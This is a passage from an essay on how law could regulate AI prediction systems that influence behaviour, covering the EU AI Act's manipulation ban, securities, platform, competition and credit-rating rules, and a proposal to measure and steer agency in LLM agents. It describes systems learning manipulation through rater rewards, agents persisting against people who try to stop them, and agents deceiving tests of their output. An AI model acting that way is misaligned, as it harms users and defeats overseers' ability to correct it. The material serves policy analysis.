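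Even the rules based on intent don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, the start date for the uses on this list was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The regulation cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the delay. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

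### The dispute over the manipulation ban

The AI Act's ban on manipulation, in Article 5, has applied since February 2025. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban has four conditions:

1. Somebody puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
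3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Manipulation can fall under the ban even if nobody intends it. The guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because people rate it higher during training when it uses them, which is one way a system can acquire an incentive to influence. But they exclude "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions, and they exclude lawful persuasion altogether. A published forecast of a bank run would normally fall outside the ban, since depositors who read it and withdraw their money may be making a well-informed decision.

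Critics called earlier drafts of the ban too narrow. The 2021 draft covered only subliminal techniques and systems that exploited groups made vulnerable by age or disability. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, argued that influence becomes manipulative when its intent is hidden, even if its content is visible. For example, a tobacco company might pay influencers to put cigarettes in their videos without teenage viewers knowing about the payment. Cohen added that machine learning can find the particular weaknesses of one person, who may not belong to any group that the law considers vulnerable.

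Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues came to a similar view from psychology in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (2023). Scientists usually call a stimulus subliminal if people don't notice perceiving it. The effects tend to disappear within a tenth of a second, and can be harmless or useful. In one experiment, vibrations in car seats and seat belts seemed to help drivers save energy even when the drivers didn't notice them. People can often notice the more worrying techniques, though. Uber, for instance, told drivers who were about to finish work that they were only a few dollars short of an arbitrary earnings target.

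Bermúdez and colleagues proposed a broader reading of "subliminal", but warned that a definition covering every kind of influence would make companies run expensive checks on harmless systems. Huawei funded their work, which is a reason for some caution about the warning, though the checks would be a real expense.

The final law addresses much of this criticism by also covering manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the guidelines cover influence that people notice but can't resist. The requirement of significant harm is harder to defend. The guidelines take into account how many people are affected, but say that the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant". In the election example, 10,000 people changed their votes, but none of them suffered significant harm.

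*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a post by academics on the OECD's AI policy site, argued that small changes in behaviour can add up to larger changes in a person's life. It proposed that the law also count harm to people's time and autonomy. Boine's doctoral thesis in law, *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (2025), argues that the EU's ban is still too narrow because it rests on flawed assumptions about human rationality and free will.

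The critics are right that much influence falls outside the ban, but widening the ban may not be the best response. A company that breaks it faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Extending it to every system that wastes people's time would threaten games, television schedules and most advertising. The gap better supports lighter duties, such as requiring companies to measure and report their systems' effects.

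### Whether regulators can recognise influence

Almost everything influences somebody, so a rule about influence could easily cover too much, as a 2023 proposal by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) shows. The SEC, which regulates the country's investment industry, was concerned about brokers and advisers using predictive software to put their own profits ahead of their customers' interests. For example, a trading app might learn which notifications make people trade more often. Under the proposed rule, a firm that found such a conflict of interest would have had to eliminate it or neutralise its effect, not just tell customers about it.

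The SEC's proposed rule would have covered any algorithm, model or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". Hester Peirce, a commissioner who opposed the proposal, objected that this could include spreadsheets and mathematical formulas. Firms also complained that they would have to examine ordinary tools for conflicts and document the results. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with more than a dozen others. The agency's leadership had changed by then, so the withdrawal doesn't prove the idea was unworkable.

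The definition described what the software does, regardless of how much it affects people's decisions. Both a retirement calculator and a notification that doubled customers' trading would have met it. A better definition would set a threshold for that effect, and other laws already come closer to doing so.

The AI Act has a test of this kind. Under Article 6, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a system on the high-risk list can be exempt from the rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The system must also meet a further condition, such as performing only a narrow procedural task, and the exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals.

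A regulator could test material influence by experiment. Suppose a court gives judges an AI research tool in a random half of their cases. If they allow 40% of appeals with the tool and 25% without it, the tool changes at least 15 decisions in every 100. The law sets no threshold for whether 15 is material, but a court or regulator could set one, and companies would then know what to measure.

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 places special duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. At least once a year, these services must assess systemic risks, including negative effects on elections, public debate, public health and people's mental well-being, and consider how their recommender systems contribute to them. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and offer users a version of each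 recommender that does not rely on profiling. In December 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over election risks after Romania's presidential election.

"Systemic risk" is much broader in the Digital Services Act than in the AI Act, because it doesn't depend on how capable the software is or whether anybody intended the harm. The Digital Services Act is therefore the best objection to the claim that existing law misses influence. But its systemic-risk rules wouldn't cover a vendor that sells volatility forecasts to a thousand funds, because the vendor isn't a platform and has far fewer than the required 45 million users.

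Competition law goes further by examining how much behaviour changes. In a self-preferencing case, a dominant firm is accused of favouring its own services over those of rivals that depend on it. When the European Commission fined Google about €2.4 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, the evidence included a finding that moving the first search result to third place cut its clicks by about half.

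When a firm favours its own products, competition lawyers sometimes call this steering customers, although the aim is profit and not more accurate prediction. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine against Google in 2024, but held that a dominant firm does not automatically break the law by favouring its own products. The Commission had to show that Google's conduct could harm competition. Since 2024 another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, has banned the largest platforms from favouring their own services in rankings, so the Commission no longer has to show possible harm in each case.

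The third premise is therefore true of only some systems. Regulators can measure how a ranking changes clicks, because a platform makes millions of similar decisions and can vary them at random. They can't do this for a single public forecast that everybody reads at once.

### Free speech and useful warnings

A published forecast is also speech, so restricting it can violate freedom of expression. Many countries directly restrict the influence of predictions by banning the publication of new opinion polls shortly before an election. France's ban once lasted a week, but in 2001 the country's highest court for civil and criminal cases found that this violated freedom of expression. The ban now covers only election day and the day before. Canada's Supreme Court struck down a three-day ban in 1998, partly because the government had too little evidence that polls misled voters.

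The United States protects speech even more strongly. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's use of its own content standards to choose which posts to show as protected expression. The Court left open whether the same protection applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave. A law that restricted which probabilities forecasters could publish would almost certainly face a constitutional challenge.

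Limiting influence would also suppress useful predictions. If a flood warning persuades 8,000 of a valley's 10,000 residents to leave, it has ten times the influence of a false rumour that persuades 800. A legal cap on influence would affect the warning first. Requiring an official to approve each forecast might be almost as bad, because approval could delay a flood warning until it was useless.

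These objections are decisive against making influence an offence, but weaker against using a system's influence to decide whether its operator must test it, keep records and disclose conflicts of interest. A weather service, for example, could do all of this without delaying its warnings.

EU law on credit rating agencies shows what such duties could look like. A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay, and it can partly fulfil itself, because a downgrade may raise the borrower's interest costs. The EU began regulating the agencies in 2009, after the financial crisis, and added rules in 2013, after the euro debt crisis:

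- Agencies have to disclose their methods and past performance.
- They normally publish unsolicited ratings of governments on no more than three dates a year, set in advance. The dates are Fridays, and publication has to take place outside trading hours.
- Banks and funds must make their own assessments of credit risk and not rely solely or mechanically on ratings.
- Investors can claim damages if an agency breaks certain rules deliberately or through gross negligence and this affects a rating they relied on.
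- Public authorities may not interfere with the content of ratings.

The timing rule gives investors a weekend to think before they can trade. The rule against mechanical reliance governs the reaction to a forecast rather than the forecast itself, and the last rule protects the agency's freedom to say that a government might default. The rules don't guarantee good ratings or a competitive market, and three agencies still dominate the industry. But they show that a government can regulate the influence of predictions without dictating their content.

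### Other targets for regulation

The simplest alternative is to wait for proof of harm. Forecasters could then publish freely, and courts would judge actual harm instead of guessing at possible harm. This approach protects useful predictions better than any other, but causation is hard to prove. Several explanations fitted the fall in share prices after the Citrini essay, and an investor who lost money would have had little chance of showing which one was right. Lawsuits also come too late for irreparable harm, such as a war.

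Rules for particular sectors make better use of expert knowledge. If a hospital's readmission forecasts became less accurate, a general regulator might demand a correction, while a medical regulator would be more likely to ask whether extra care for high-risk patients had prevented the predicted readmissions. Legislators can also respond to a specific problem, as New York State did in 2025 when it banned rent-setting software that pools data from several landlords. But sector rules leave gaps when the same forecast affects banks, insurers and governments, or when a new use has no regulator yet.

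When harm comes from many people using the same model, the most direct target for regulation is that concentration. In the earlier volatility example, the funds' selling added 1.4 percentage points to volatility. If half the funds had used a method that didn't lead them to sell, the selling would have added only about half a percentage point. A regulator could aim for this kind of variety without judging whether either model was right, though it would have to check that the models really differed.

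Limiting concentration does little to prevent harm that a single system can cause by itself. Ten hospitals could each build a different model and still withhold radiotherapy from the patients it would help. Breaking up a supplier can also make prices less accurate if the funds' own errors were already correlated, as in the earlier example of 100 funds.

The best argument for regulating agency is that agents can keep pursuing a harmful goal when people try to stop them. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph propose measuring agency directly in agents built on large language models, using three dimensions: keeping the same preferences across tasks, operating without human oversight, and persisting with a goal when something blocks it. They chose dimensions independent of intelligence so that a regulator could allow a very capable system as long as its agency was low.

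Their method would use probes, which are simple models that detect a property from a language model's internal activity. Developers would then adjust that activity. In simplified form, they would replace

h with h + αv

where h is a list of numbers representing the model's activity at one layer, v is the direction associated with a dimension such as goal persistence, and α sets how far to push the model up or down that dimension. An agent might find it harder to deceive a test of its internal activity than a test of what it writes.

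Boddy and Joseph suggest four uses for such measurements: tests before release, stricter limits on agency in sensitive industries, insurance premiums that rise with agency, and an absolute ceiling to prevent society-wide disasters. They report no experiments and accept that the approach still needs testing. Even if the approach worked perfectly, a volatility model would correctly receive a low agency score and pass every test, whether or not a thousand funds were about to sell.

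### Four test cases

The table compares the five targets on four kinds of prediction system.

| Target | Shared volatility model | Rent recommender | Feed ranking | Public AI forecast of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Covers it, if regulators know who uses it | Covers it, and rents are measurable | Covers it, but effects on attitudes are uncertain | Covers it, but the effect is almost impossible to measure |
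| Proven harm | Comes after the crash, with no clear culprit | Works, but slowly | Weak, because most users lose little | Too late |
| Sector rules | Strong, because funds already have regulators | Strong | Strong for large platforms in the EU | Usually none |
| Concentration | Strongest | Helps if one vendor dominates | Helps if users can easily leave | Helps if governments rely on one forecaster |
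| Agency | Misses it | Mostly misses it while people approve rents | Depends on how the platform trains it | Misses it |

Concentration is the best target for regulating the shared volatility model, but regulators would have to measure the forecast's influence, not just the vendor's market share. A vendor with 60% of the market may do little harm if its customers treat the forecast as one opinion among several, while a vendor with 30% could be dangerous if its customers' risk limits follow the forecast automatically. Financial regulators could ask funds which forecasts their limits depend on, then simulate how much the funds would sell after a shock. Any rule that followed could be modeled on the one against mechanical reliance on credit ratings.

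A new law about influence would add least in the case of the rent recommender, because American competition law has already dealt with RealPage's use of confidential data. It would be most useful against separate pricing programs that learn to keep rents high without any agreement. The law could require large vendors to let researchers switch recommendations off for a random selection of buildings and compare the rents. Even then, high rents alone wouldn't prove collusion, because good software also raises rents when demand is strong.

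Regulators can measure the influence of a feed ranking because it has enough users and makes enough decisions, and the Digital Services Act already gives them a reason to do so. Choosing a remedy is harder. The Act's right to a feed without profiling may not be enough, since turning off X's algorithm had no significant effect on users' opinions. Platforms could run long experiments on whole groups of friends before making a large change to the ranking, and publish the results. This would respect free speech better than a rule about which posts to promote, but it would be expensive, and users would have to agree to take part.

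A public AI forecast of war is the hardest case for regulation, whatever the regulation targets. Suppose a company with an excellent record publishes a 30% chance that one country will invade another within a month. The threatened country might mobilise, which could deter the attack or provoke it. Nobody could show afterwards which effect the forecast had, because nobody could observe what would have happened without it. Suppressing an accurate warning could lead to as many deaths as publishing a false one.

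At most, a law could reasonably borrow from the rules for credit ratings and require the company to disclose its method, its past record and any money it stood to make from the forecast, such as from a bet on a prediction market. Giving both governments a day's notice is less attractive. Credit rating agencies give borrowers notice so they can correct factual errors, but a government that learned of a damaging forecast early might put pressure on the company, or attack before the other side had read it.
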